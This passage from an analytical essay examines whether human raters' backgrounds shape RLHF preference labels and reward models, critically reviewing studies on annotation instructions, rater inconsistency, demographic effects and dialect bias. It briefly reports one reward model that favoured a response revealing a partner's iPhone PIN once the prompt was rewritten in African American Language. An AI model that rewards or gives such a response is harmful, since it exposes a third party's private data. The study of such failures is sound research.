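Most items are less contentious, and a rater who disagrees with the others on a few remarks a week would easily pass the test. The danger is greater when the test consists of sensitive material, as part of OpenAI's did.

Such checks may also change what raters report. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling from 2020 to 2025 and found that researchers commonly select raters for speed, past accuracy and low disagreement, and treat the remaining disagreement as noise. It also reports that workers in insecure jobs put compliance with the client ahead of their honest view to avoid losing money. The review's search terms included "positionality" and "epistemic justice", which may have tilted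 it towards critical papers, but the incentive is real and might lead one of the three raters in the example to keep quiet next time.

The fourth premise therefore holds for many rating projects, though for a different reason. Reviewers in a homogeneous field miss a slant because they share it, whereas a rater may notice the slant but have the observation recorded as a mistake. This can happen in a pool of any composition, so the checks can fail even in a diverse one. The failure is closer to a breach of Longino's second condition, that criticism should sometimes change what the community believes.

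### Two kinds of instruction

Whether disagreement counts as a mistake should depend on what the raters had to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive instructions, which ask for the rater's own view, from prescriptive ones, which ask the rater to apply a view that somebody else has written down. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language.)

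They tested the difference by randomly dividing 60 raters into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to judge whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group, but with only a short definition of hate speech.

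| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Prescriptive, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In the descriptive group, raters who labelled posts at random in the same overall proportions would have agreed about 67% of the time. The actual agreement of 73.9% is therefore only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

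The guidelines had a very large effect, and because they were assigned at random, differences in the raters' backgrounds are unlikely to explain it. In the control group, a short definition left raters about as divided as no definition did, and they disagreed about much the same posts, which suggests that they relied on their own views. Words such as "helpful" and "harmless", even with a few lines of explanation, may therefore constrain raters less than designers suppose.

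Agreement is a reasonable, if noisy, measure of quality under prescriptive instructions, because disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that they need work. Under descriptive instructions, agreement mostly shows how contentious the subject is. Röttger and colleagues warn that reducing descriptive labels to a majority verdict can discard the minority beliefs that the labels were meant to capture. They think most language datasets fall between the two approaches, without properly surveying opinion or consistently applying one standard.

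### Ratings without a settled preference

Descriptive instructions assume that raters have a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many raters have none. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these non-attitudes from three other kinds of response: constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out; artefacts, which come from a misread or badly designed task; and genuine preferences, which tend to stay the same over time and when the wording changes.

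They looked for unstable ratings in two datasets. One was PRISM, for which Kirk and colleagues deliberately recruited a varied pool of raters. Of 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person scored responses to very similar prompts, 136 (20%) differed by at least 15 points out of 100. That figure overstates the instability, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts and responses, and people may reasonably score different responses differently.

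Of the 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were all the same, Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, a variation that is hard to attribute to social position.

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system, from 0 to 100, according to their own values. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent except in wording. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override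 a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

Li and colleagues' most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests and shifts the average rating by more than 13 points, but their appendix supports smaller figures. They simulated panels of five raters. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. Panels from the less consistent half differed from those drawn from everyone on 11 requests, and the 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts. The 13 points is the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. They also deliberately chose borderline requests, on which verdicts flip easily.

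The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as harm to children, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. But requests within a theme range from mild to severe, so a rater who carefully separates the two may look inconsistent, while one who gives everything that mentions children a score near 100 will look very consistent. This might partly explain why the "consistent" raters were also stricter.

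Even with smaller numbers, the objection weakens versions of the critique that treat a single label as the expression of a standpoint, because the same rater might have chosen differently at another time. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so it isn't confined to one kind of person.

But averaging many ratings tends to remove random variation, not a shared leaning. Suppose individual ratings vary randomly by about 20 points and one group of raters is, on average, four points stricter than another. Averaging 400 independent ratings shrinks the random variation to about one point but leaves the four-point difference. Unstable ratings therefore make the influence of social position harder to see in individual labels, but they don't show that it is absent.

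Constructed preferences may strengthen a different version of the critique. If people build a judgement from whatever stands out, the wording of the question matters more, and the designers or the model usually supply that wording. A rater with no settled opinion about adults who live with their parents may form one because the question says they "still" live there.

### A varied pool with one rulebook

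Suppose that a developer recruits 20 raters from ten countries, and half of the raters live with their parents or in-laws. The developer trains them for a week on a rulebook that includes the rule "Prefer the response that does more to encourage the user's independence." When the raters compare responses A and B, 19 choose B, including people who live with their parents and see nothing odd about living that way. Any two raters agree 90% of the time. The developer can truthfully advertise an international pool and excellent agreement.

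On this question the labels reflect the standpoint of whoever wrote the rule. To confirm this, one could keep the same raters and change the rule to "Respect different family arrangements", which should turn most of the Bs into As. Replacing the raters under the original rule should change very little. Röttger and colleagues varied the instructions in this way but did not also compare raters from different backgrounds following the same guidelines.

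The rulebook won't cover everything. Another user writes, "My brother wants to move in with my wife and me. How do we make it work?" The rule does not specify whose independence to encourage, so raters have to use their own sense of what brothers owe each other, and a varied pool may give more varied answers. Röttger and colleagues recommend diverse raters even for prescriptive work because every set of guidelines has gaps like this.

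The dataset therefore mixes the rule-writers' standpoint with the raters', and normally nobody can separate the two afterwards. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters do not usually record which guideline they relied on for each label. One project on antisemitism did require this, and the same practice would show a developer which cases its rules did not cover.

Miceli and colleagues saw something close to this case at a company in Sofia, where about 98% of the workers were refugees from the Middle East. A Bulgarian client sent photographs for a facial recognition system and asked for the ethnicity of each face. The permitted answers were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". The workers had no category for people from the Middle East, and the only label for Black people was specific to one country. A critic who looked only at the raters'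 backgrounds would have found an unusually marginalised group, but the labels followed the client's list.

The worker who managed the project called it easy and said nobody had asked him about it. He may simply have agreed with the list. But the interviews were in English, which many of the workers spoke with difficulty, and the company's founder had suggested whom to interview. The absence of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the workers had none.

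One advantage of a written rulebook over 20 people's intuitions is that outsiders can read it and object, but only if the developer publishes it. Facebook's 300-page guidelines for moderators reached the press through a whistleblower in 2021. Even in another of the Sofia company's projects, which dealt only with damaged cars, the client would not let Miceli and colleagues describe the labels in detail because it considered them a strategic advantage.

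## How far a rater's background shows in the labels

The critique's second premise, influence, holds that raters' social position affects their labels. Their position could affect labels most in cases the rulebook doesn't settle. People who argue about this often confuse whether groups of raters differ on average with how well a rater's group predicts that rater's label.

### Group averages and single labels

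Suppose 200 raters judge the remark "Still with your parents? Don't worry, you'll get there." Half of them grew up in three-generation households, and 60 of those 100 find it condescending, compared with 40 of the other 100. With groups of this size, chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. Yet someone who guessed each rater's answer from their upbringing would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

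Statisticians usually express this as the share of variance that a characteristic explains. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), where p is the proportion who say yes. For all 200 raters, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and within each group it is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Knowing the group removes 0.01 of the 0.25, so upbringing explains 4% of the variance.

A rater's earlier labels can predict their later ones much better than their background can. If raters give the same verdict on similar remarks 80% of the time, we can predict a rater's next verdict with 80% accuracy from one earlier verdict, without knowing where they grew up.

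Even with a figure as low as four per cent, a developer could get very different labels from the two groups. If eleven raters vote, the jury theorem implies that the majority would call the remark condescending about 75% of the time in the first group and 25% in the second. Whom a developer hires can therefore matter even when background only weakly predicts an individual rater's label.

### Average differences between groups

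The best-known evidence that raters' backgrounds affect their labels concerns offensive language. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five were hostile to Black people, five were harmless and written in African American English (the dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearing. Participants then answered questions about their politics and attitudes.

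On average, Black participants rated the offensiveness of the anti-Black posts at 3.85 out of 5 and white participants at 3.59. The gap is about 0.3 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white participant about 58% of the time. Women rated these posts higher than men by a similar amount. Attitudes were more strongly related to the ratings, which had a correlation of −0.37 with conservatism and −0.51 with a scale of racist beliefs. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variance in ratings that each measure explains, 14% and 26%. Race explains about 1% in this sample, partly because only 13% of the participants were Black.

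The figure for racist beliefs is less impressive than it looks, because the scale and the ratings partly measure the same opinion. The scale covers denial that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts read "Where is white history month?" Someone who sympathises with that post will tend to score high on the scale and also find the post inoffensive.

Sap and colleagues expected white participants to find the posts in African American English more offensive than Black participants did. They found no reliable difference (0.14 standard deviations), but with only about 83 Black participants, they could not rule out a gap as large as the one on the anti-Black posts. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which mixed dialect with swearing or slurs. Conservatives in this study rated the posts in dialect as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Conservatives therefore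 gave milder labels than liberals to anti-Black posts but harsher labels to posts in dialect.

Most labelling projects collect only three to five ratings per item, too few to compare groups. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had every rater judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers across three age bands and four racial or ethnic groups, and dropped 19 for careless work. Because the remaining 104 all saw the same conversations, differences between the groups' ratings cannot come from what they read.

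One comparison measured how far members of each group agreed with one another. On inter-rater reliability, which usually allows for chance agreement, Latino raters agreed most. On two simpler measures, including the share of a group that chose its most popular answer, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. A group that marks nearly everything safe will score high on the simpler measures even if its members disagree about which conversations are unsafe, so the order of the groups depends on how agreement is measured. These results suggest that a group's average describes its members better in some groups than in others, but they don't show that any group is stricter than another.

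PRISM is closer to what developers collect, because its participants scored responses in conversations they had started themselves. Background had some effect on what they talked about. Kirk and colleagues estimated the links between participants' identities and 22 topics, and 11% were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender more often than men did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

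Preferences varied by place too. One model fell four places in the ranking when only Americans' scores counted, another fell seven places in Asia, and a third rose seven in Africa. Some of this movement may be noise, because rankings of the leading models also differed greatly between random samples of 100 participants. Some may also reflect topic, since models did better on some topics than on others and topics differed by region. Kirk and colleagues partly dealt with this by balancing the types of conversation. They also found groups of participants who had asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists, but still disagreed about the answers.

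They then simulated letting a panel pick one model for everybody. In the American sample, panels of 100 white people chose models that suited the whole population at least as well as the choices of representative panels of the same size, but suited non-white participants worse. A good average can therefore hide a loss to a minority. No choice suited most people, since even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being preferred when participants saw it beside three others picked at random.

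In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find recurring differences between paired responses and measured how each one changed a response's chance of being preferred. In Community Alignment, a public preference dataset, raters disagreed most about whether a response should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most favoured lists, but an estimated 18% favoured paragraphs. The effect of this feature varied almost twice as much between raters as that of any other. Some preferences did differ by country, gender and politics, but formatting divided raters in this dataset more than conflicts of values did.

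### Predicting one person's label

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured how much of the variation in labels could be explained by everything recorded about the raters. They fitted a regression to each of ten existing sets of labels, separating the effect of the raters' characteristics from differences between the texts. For comparison, they did the same for Americans' votes in the 2012 presidential election. The table gives some of their results. Its last column shows the variation explained by background as a share of the variation the text leaves unexplained, which is the variation among people judging the same thing.

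| What people judged | Text | Background | Background's share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of behaviour (volunteers, 87 countries) | 51% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Politeness of emails | 44% | 1.4% | 3% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 29% | 2.9% | 4% |
| Toxicity of tweets (Sap and colleagues' data) | 57% | 4.5% | 10% |
| Irony (raters in five countries) | 20% | 9.1% | 11% |
| Acceptability of behaviour (mostly US) | 34% | 9.7% | 15% |
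| Toxicity of posts from three sites | 24% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Presidential vote | – | 72% | – |

The result for voting shows that the method can detect a strong influence where one exists. For the labels, background never explains more than about a tenth of the total, even though in both toxicity rows it includes attitudes as well as demographics. The two rows on acceptable behaviour differ about twentyfold, so the figures depend heavily on the dataset. Much of the volunteers' personal information was missing, which may explain why the figure in the first row is so low.

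Background explains 4.5% of the variation in the labels in Sap and colleagues' data, while racist beliefs alone explained 26% of the variation in ratings of anti-Black posts. The figures differ partly because the 26% concerns each person's average over five posts, which is steadier than a single label. They also differ because Hu and Collier's regression gives each characteristic one effect across all the texts. Suppose conservatives rate anti-Black posts half a point lower than liberals do, and posts in African American English half a point higher. In a dataset with equal numbers of each kind of post, the two effects cancel, and politics appears to explain nothing. Hu and Collier describe their model as a weak baseline for this kind of reason, so their percentages are better read as a minimum than as an estimate of background's whole influence.

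A trained language model could in principle pick up the patterns that such a regression misses. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using 147,297 labels from 2,614 American raters who had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety (the DICES labels) or sentiment. They trained Llama 3, Meta's open model, to predict a given rater's label, using the same kind of design as a reward model. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

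When the model had already seen other labels by the same raters, demographics improved its predictions a little, and each rater's identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identification number brought almost no further improvement. For raters the model had never seen, demographics barely helped.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that the small gain in the first test came mostly from raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data. The four details identified each of these raters, and the model had learned the individual habits of, say, the only Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree. For raters who shared a profile with many others, demographics brought no consistent improvement.

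This is good evidence against guessing a rater's view from a demographic form, but weaker evidence about social position, because an identification number stands for everything stable about a person. That includes temperament and a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale, but also a religious upbringing or ten years of caring for a parent, none of which the four demographic details record. The raters were also all American, so the test could not detect differences between countries. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that a 2023 study by Eve Fleisig and others found the reverse, with demographics improving predictions and identification numbers making them worse.

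A developer can therefore predict how the 28-year-old graduate in Manila will judge family life more accurately from 20 of her past ratings than from her nationality. But past ratings can't help the developer decide whom to recruit, because nobody has rated anything yet.

### Whether experience has to be activated

A demographic form may also fail if people achieve a standpoint by reflecting on their experience. A rater such as Anita, who grew up in a three-generation house without thinking much about it, may then have relevant experience and not use it. Recruiting her would change little unless something brought that experience to mind.

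Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tried to do this with a conversation. They used 30 artificial posts on immigration, religion and gender that a reader could take as either ordinary opinion or veiled hostility, such as "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." Half of the 104 participants had profiles that suggested direct experience of the issue, such as having migrated, and half did not.

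Sixty participants first read a scene about a public dispute, then answered roughly five questions from a language model about their own lives. The model turned their answers into a short first-person account, which they could reread while labelling. The other 44 went straight to labelling. Everybody rated ten posts for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, giving 1,040 labels. The average ratings were as follows.

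| Participants | No conversation | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited for relevant experience | 2.88 | 3.16 |
| Not recruited for it | 2.68 | 3.08 |

Overall, participants who had the conversation gave higher average harm ratings than those who did not (3.12 versus 2.78, p = .029). A randomly chosen participant who had the conversation would give a higher average than a randomly chosen one who had not about five times in eight. The share of labels in the top category, "clearly harmful", was also higher with the conversation, at 17.3% compared with 9.5%. Recruiting participants for their experience made no detectable difference to the harm ratings (p = .61), although those participants said the posts felt more relevant to them.

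The second result shows only that any effect of screening was too small for the study to detect, not that lived experience is irrelevant. In both columns, the people recruited for experience gave slightly higher ratings, and with 52 people in each row the study could have missed a modest difference. The screening also tested only one kind of experience per topic, and some participants it classed as lacking experience drew on other kinds. On the gender posts, for example, some wrote about class or the region where they grew up.

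Agreement fell after the conversation, from 0.111 to 0.066 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Munir and colleagues see this as a sign that the conversation brought out different readings in different people. The drop came from the posts on religion and gender, with only 12 raters in each condition. In the immigration scenario, which had more than half of the participants, agreement rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.096. All these values are close to chance because the researchers had chosen posts that people would disagree on.

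Participants in the conversation group also knew that the study concerned lived experience, and may have looked harder for harm because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Munir and colleagues reply that falling agreement counts against this "demand effect", since people who follow the same cue should converge. But that holds only if they all follow it to the same degree, because ratings spread out when some people follow the cue and others ignore it.

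A better comparison would have given the other 44 participants a conversation too, perhaps about cooking. Without that, we can't tell whether recalling experience changed the ratings or whether reading about an angry town meeting was enough to change them. The model may also have added things that participants didn't say. Five of the 12 first-person accounts that the researchers checked included something that the participant's answers did not support.

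The written explanations offer some support for the researchers' interpretation. In a sample from 24 participants, 51% of the explanations after a conversation appealed to the rater's own experience, identity or familiarity with a way of talking, compared with 21% without one. Raters did this mainly when their explanation took up a theme from their own account. Among the other explanations after a conversation, the figure was 30%, which the study could not distinguish from the group without conversations, so an experience the rater recently mentioned does not automatically affect the next label.

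In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) had 30 online workers rate the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for skincare. As they worked, the raters marked the passages that influenced them and said which parts of their identity were involved. Five were interviewed afterwards. One Black woman connected the job advertisement with her gender but the skincare advertisement with her ethnicity, so no single entry on a form would have described her position in both tasks.

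One Black woman thought the skincare text implied that darker skin was inferior. Another said its promise of "flawless fairness" made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin. Both reactions are clearly connected to race, but they are opposite, so an average for Black women would hide both.

Some workers changed their minds. One had called the job advertisement very fair, then noticed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude fluent non-native speakers. Others wrote only a word or two, and some found the task upsetting because it brought back memories of discrimination or made them feel guilty about their advantages. The study had no control group and prompted workers to connect their judgements with their identity, so it cannot show how often they would do so on their own. It does suggest that reflection can distress raters, and an employer paying by the task may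 not compensate them for that.

### Politics, strain and the question itself

Politics and attitudes predicted the ratings of anti-Black posts better than race did, but social position may still matter, because it can affect ratings by shaping attitudes. If growing up Black in the United States makes a person more alert to racism, comparing people with equal attitudes hides that influence. Zuberi made a similar complaint about holding schooling fixed. For choosing raters, though, attitudes are still more useful to know than race, since people of the same race vary so much in them.

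Tiredness and distress could affect labels as well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged strain may favour responses that comfort the user immediately. Suppose that 20% of the labels come from raters in this state and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. Overall, the comforting response is then chosen three percentage points more often, however many labels the developer collects.

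This is only a hypothesis, because the evidence of strain comes mainly from people who moderate violent and abusive material, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence about preference raters is limited. It is still useful to anyone comparing raters by country. Raters in one country may all work for the same contractor, on the same shifts and for the same pay, so a difference in working conditions could be mistaken for a difference in culture.

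The wording of the question also affects which differences appear. In Sap and colleagues' study, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts as more offensive than white participants did, but the two groups did not reliably differ when asked how racist the same posts were. People with traditional values rated swearing as more offensive (a correlation of 0.25) but no more racist. A developer who asks whether a response is "offensive" will therefore pick up raters' views on bad language as well as on prejudice.

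Finally, people choose differently in different settings. Movva and colleagues compared seven datasets and found that some preferences reversed between them. Visitors to LMArena, a public website for comparing chatbots, were 31 points less likely to choose a response if it refused the request. But in the data from Anthropic's 2022 project, a response was 14 points less likely to win if it engaged with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it. The two groups may well have had different values, but they also saw different requests and had different reasons for taking part. For example, a curious visitor trying to provoke a chatbot has little reason to choose a refusal.

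Another finding by Movva and colleagues shows how easy it is to mistake such a choice for a value. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. When they read the examples, they found that the users had generally asked about things unrelated to sustainability. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

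### Where background matters most and least

Raters' backgrounds do affect their labels on average on some tasks, and the evidence is strongest when a text attacks a group or touches a political conflict. The literature review by Munir and colleagues reports that raters are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. Orlikowski and colleagues found demographics of little use in general, but they also note that earlier studies show the largest effects when the content matches the rater's identity, as when gay raters judge homophobic posts.

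Hu and Collier's figures suggest that judgements of irony and acceptable behaviour may come next, though contradictory results for acceptable behaviour make its place uncertain. Politeness comes near the bottom, which is surprising given how much it varies around the world, but everyone who rated the emails lived in the United States. They could disagree about whether a message was curt while sharing the assumption that it is fine to call an older stranger by her first name. The low figure covers only differences among people in the United States, so a company that hires raters in Manila, Dhaka and Denver should not rely on it.

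Raters disagree strongly about whether responses should use lists or paragraphs, but a preference for bullet points doesn't obviously reflect a rater's social position, and a developer can let each user choose. Movva and colleagues found that learning this one preference from up to 16 of a rater's conversations improved predictions of that person's other choices by as much as 1.1%.

The question about living with one's parents at thirty probably belongs nearer the top, since some raters live that way themselves. The relevant group would then be people who live with their parents or grew up around others who did, and age, gender, race and education identify them only roughly. Most of the percentages above also come from people rating one text at a time, often one chosen for being offensive. Raters who compare two responses from the same model have less room to disagree, especially if both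 responses recommend moving out.

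## How far the raters' judgements reach the trained model

The critique's third premise is that a product reflects its judges' position but is taken to be neutral. Groups of raters differ on average on some subjects. Training could shrink those differences, because a reward model pools many people's choices. It could also enlarge them, because a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model can lead the trained model to give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. The most direct way to find out is to train copies of the same model on different groups' ratings and compare what they write.

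### One group's ratings at a time

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The responses came from a small open model with no safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes instructed to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy.

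Men rated the responses as less toxic than women did, where "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful, threatening or hostile to a group. Ali and colleagues report a difference of 18%, measured in odds. If 40% of women agreed that a response was toxic, the estimate implies that about 35% of otherwise similar men would. Conservatives saw more emotional awareness in the responses than liberals did, and Black participants saw more than white participants. If 40% of liberals and 40% of white participants agreed that a response was emotionally aware, the estimates imply that about 46% of conservatives and 49% of Black participants would.

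The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train seven open models on each group's ratings separately, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score the trained models' responses. Each response scored either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the average score by 0.049, or about five more emotionally aware responses per hundred, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

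The groups that saw more emotional awareness therefore produced models that scored lower on it. Uniformly generous rating does not explain this, because direct preference optimization learns from which of two responses ranks higher, and adding a point to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Generosity matters only if it obscures the ranking, for instance because a rater gives top marks both to a warm response and to a merely polite one. Ali and colleagues attribute the shifts to basic differences in how the groups evaluate harm and emotional quality. Their explanation is compatible with this possibility but does not identify the differences responsible.

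The direction also depends on the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Ali and colleagues call the higher scores "improvements", but they are improvements by the judge's standard. Black participants may have recognised a kind of emotional awareness that GPT-4o-mini does not detect, in which case a model trained on their ratings could be more aware by their standard and less aware by the judge's. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the judge 85% of the time, but that cannot settle whose standard is right. The study uses a model with values of unknown origin to measure whose values another model picks up, which is a small example of the third premise.

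The effects were statistically reliable when the researchers pooled the seven models (p-values from 0.001 to 0.010). However, all seven were trained on the same sets of ratings, so the results don't show whether other raters from the same groups would have produced the same effects. Only 138 participants were Black, which gives at most 690 ratings of each quality, spread over 1,761 responses. The Black and white raters therefore judged largely different texts. Splitting the white raters at random into two halves, and training a model on each, would show how large a gap can arise by chance.

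A difference between men and women is also most likely to appear on prompts about gender, so 0.035 probably overstates the effect on ordinary requests. And the experiment compares extremes, since no developer would hire only liberals or only conservatives. If the effect is proportional, changing a pool from 40% liberal to 60% liberal would raise the emotional awareness score by about 0.01. A user would not notice that in one conversation, but it could still affect many responses across millions of users.

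### The same raters, combined differently

Ali and colleagues also kept the raters fixed and changed how they combined the ratings. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with a model that had none of this training. The reduction was 0.229 with the average rating for each response, 0.158 with a majority vote, 0.146 with one rater's answer chosen at random, and 0.039 with only the responses on which all raters agreed.

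These figures can't be compared directly with the 0.035 for gender, which is a gap between two trained models. The table gives every figure as a gap of that kind, and adds two other technical choices the researchers tested.

| Choice | Gap in toxicity between the two trained models |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale or two-point scale | 0.044 |
| Every rating or a majority vote | 0.084 |
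| Direct preference optimization or GRPO | 0.139 |
| Every rating or full agreement only | 0.203 |

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to the same prompt against one another. In that comparison, the researchers trained the models on toxicity and emotional awareness together.

How the designers used the ratings therefore made more difference than whether men or women gave them. A critic who wants to know why a chatbot is ruder than it might be should probably ask first how the ratings were combined.

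Ali and colleagues also conclude that disagreement among raters carries information that a majority vote discards. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the rules for combining ratings leave very different amounts of data. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 training examples, while a majority vote gives 1,761. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so requiring full agreement leaves only about 260. A model trained on a twentieth of the data would probably change less, whatever the missing ratings were.

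Averaging is a better comparison for the majority vote because both leave one label per response, and averaging still did better by 0.071. But each response had only about three raters choosing among five answers, so all three will often have disagreed, and the researchers broke such ties at random. In those cases a majority vote amounts to picking one rater's answer at random, which may explain why it did hardly better than random selection. Averaging could have done better by reducing noise, without preserving any minority view.

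### A dialect that scores lower

Most other studies examine existing reward models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them on African American Language, the paper's name for the dialects that other researchers call African American English. The comparison dialect is what most people call standard English. Mire and colleagues call it White Mainstream English, partly because "standard" makes one group's way of speaking sound as if it belonged to no particular group.

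Mire and colleagues started with 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Each prompt comes with two responses, one of which the test counts as the right choice. Some of these choices came from human raters, and others from pairing a stronger model with a weaker one. The researchers then used software to rewrite the prompts and responses in African American Language, applying ten grammar rules and ten rules that change spellings to reflect pronunciation.

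After the rewriting, the reward models' accuracy in picking the right response fell by about four percentage points on average, with drops of between one and seven points. The fall was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred the response that gave a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

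All 17 models also scored the original responses higher than the rewritten ones, with effect sizes from 0.44 (nearly medium) to 1.03 (very large). They did so even when the prompt was in African American Language, so a chatbot trained on these scores would learn to answer people who write in it in mainstream English.

But the results changed when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American one higher, and two showed no reliable difference. These texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score, so the mixed result does not invalidate the first one. Still, linguistics students who spoke African American Language had rated the spelling software's output only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may partly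 have been penalising odd spellings that no speaker would write.

If the bias is real, it could have come from the raters, since some people hear African American Language as rude or uneducated, although Sap and colleagues found no reliable difference between Black and white raters on posts written in it. Mire and colleagues offer a simpler partial explanation, which is that the preference datasets contain very little of the dialect. A reward model trained on few examples of a dialect will handle it badly even if every rater who judged those examples was fair. The models' pretraining could also be responsible. Mire and colleagues note that little is known about who rated most reward datasets, so nobody can check whether the bias differs between models trained on judgements from different kinds of rater.

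It is also unclear what the ideal reward model would do. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Many of these users might want a chatbot that answers everyone in standard English, but it is harder to defend one that misreads their questions.

### Whose opinions the scores match

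In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. Elle had each model score every permitted answer to a survey question, then converted the scores into percentages. The match between a model's percentages and a group's answers could range from 0, the worst possible, to 1, an exact match.

How well a reward model matched people depended mostly on the model. In a second comparison, with the participants in PRISM, the match with everyone's combined answers ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. But in the American surveys, the order of groups from best to worst matched was broadly similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models. The correlation was much higher for income groups (0.91) than for ethnic groups (0.30) or groups defined by US citizenship (0.05). The best matches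 were with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

A critic who expected reward models to reflect their raters would not have predicted this, since most raters in the published pools had degrees. One explanation is that training did not pass the raters' position on to the models. Another is that the training judgements did not all come from human raters, since at least two of the seven reward models, Starling and UltraRM, learned partly from comparisons made by GPT-4.

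A third possibility is that the method makes reward models look closer to divided groups. Suppose that 80% of one group agrees with a statement and 55% of another does. A reward model that gives both answers the same score counts as 50% agreement, so it will be 30 points from the first group and five from the second. Elle found that the models matched people with strong political ideologies poorly, as one would expect if the two scores were often nearly equal. The consistent order of the groups might then partly reflect how divided each one is.

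In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) used a measure closer to what reward models do. They counted how often each of nine reward models ranked two responses in the same order as the PRISM participant who had scored them. For each model, they then found the largest gap in agreement between any two groups of participants.

| Groups compared by | Largest gap, in percentage points (range across nine models) |
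|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 |
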